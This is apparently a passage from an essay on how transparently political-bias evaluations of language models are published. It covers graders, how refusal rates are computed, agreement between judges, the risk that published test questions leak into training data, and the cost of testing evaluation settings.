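| Questions released | Ten examples | All |
| Judge's instructions released | A shortened version | In full |
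| Models' replies released | A few examples with scores | None mentioned |

OpenAI's grader scores each reply from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. A refusal can raise the score or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the grader finds it justified under the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. OpenAI found that unjustified refusals were rare and reported that its GPT-5 models had about 30% less bias than their predecessors. But it didn't explain how the grader combines the five kinds of bias into one score, so outsiders can't work out what the improvement would be if the score left out refusals or counted all of them.

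Anthropic's grader rates each reply on a scale from full compliance to unhelpful non-compliance. The estimated probability of a refusal is the sum of the grader's probabilities for the two least compliant ratings. Caveats, warnings and apologies don't affect the rating, so a disclaimer followed by an answer counts as an answer. The published refusal rates were 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5% for Claude Opus 4.1, 9% for Llama 4 Maverick and close to zero for Grok 4.

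Even this fairly detailed description doesn't fully specify how to compute the refusal rate. Anthropic averages the refusal probabilities of the two replies in a pair and applies a threshold of 0.5. The description mentions the averaging first but doesn't rule out the opposite order. Suppose a model refuses one side in every pair, and the grader gives the two replies refusal probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01. Averaging first gives 0.495, just under the threshold, so the refusal rate is 0%. Applying the threshold to each reply first gives a rate of 50%. One-sided refusals should still lower the model's score for even-handedness, Anthropic's main measure, but readers would need the scoring code to interpret the refusal rate.

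The choice of judge also affected the results. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of replies to 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one only acknowledged that the issue was complex and contested, while Claude rated such pairs as uneven. The two judges' even-handedness results differed most for Llama 4, which also had the highest refusal rate. The judges agreed on 92% of the pairs, but much of that agreement could be chance because most pairs were even-handed. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55.

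Anthropic's release lets others repeat the evaluation, but it omits the original replies and grades, which they would need to recompute the published figures. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected the share of Sonnet 4.5's replies that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%. With the replies and grades, outsiders could have found the error. A new run would have given weaker evidence of it, since Anthropic warns that results can vary between runs by somewhat more than the reported confidence intervals.

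### Objections to publishing everything

Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, and developers can train their models to answer them well. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that earlier exposure to the test material makes results harder to interpret, and that tests for memorisation are often imperfect. Withholding the questions doesn't help much when they come from a public questionnaire such as the Political Compass, whose statements anyone can already read online. There is a stronger case for withholding newly written questions.

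Researchers can hold back a random subset of their questions in case later models are trained on the published ones. If they write 600 questions and publish 500, they can test later models on both sets. A model that gives balanced answers to the published questions but takes sides on the unpublished ones may well have been trained on the published set. The researchers could deposit the 100 unpublished questions with a journal or archive, where reviewers can check them. This protection weakens over time, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

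A developer can still optimise against questions it wrote and kept private. OpenAI describes its evaluation as a way to test and train its models, so part of the 30% improvement could be specific to the questions it used. If OpenAI published the full set, outsiders could write similar questions and check whether the improvement carries over.

Another objection is that published prompts and code are much less useful once a company withdraws the model. Nine of the 12 Political Compass studies tested only closed models, which their developers can change or discontinue. Developers also remove some settings. Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that some newer models, such as GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature.

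Studies have good reason to archive the replies they collect. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what models say about themselves, comes with stored measurements that let anyone regenerate its statistics, tables and figures without calling a model. Its authors treat these measurements as the reference for their published numbers, and the code as the reference for repeating the study on new models.

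Parupudi released a record of whether each answer was correct in each configuration, and readers can recompute all the rankings from it in about ten seconds. But they would need the generated text to check whether the parser had misread any answers. Studies that use first-token scoring have to store the probabilities as well as the text, since nobody can reconstruct them from the text.

Testing every combination of format, parser and coding rule is less expensive than it seems, because only the formats require new replies. The 12 combinations in the two-model table need 200 replies per model. Both parsers and all three coding rules use the same replies, although the judge model adds a call for each one. A more thorough study with the 62 Political Compass statements, ten wordings, two option orders and ten samples would need 12,400 replies per model. Trying another string-matching parser or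 coding rule on those replies would add almost no expense.

Presenting the items differently can also save money. Kreutner and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B predict 16 survey answers for each of 7,530 people, three times. This took about nine and a half hours when the questions were asked one after another in the same conversation, under three and a half hours when each question had a fresh conversation, and just over an hour and a half when all 16 were in one prompt. But the presentation can change the answers. Researchers with a small budget could run the whole grid with all the questions in one prompt, then repeat some combinations with a fresh conversation for each question to see whether the ranking holds.

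Changing one choice at a time takes even less work, but it can miss how the choices interact. In the two-model table, A leads when researchers use the strict parser on unforced replies and drop the non-answers. Switching only to the judge model puts B ahead, while adding only the forced-choice prompt keeps A ahead. The researchers can't tell from these results which model leads when they make both changes.
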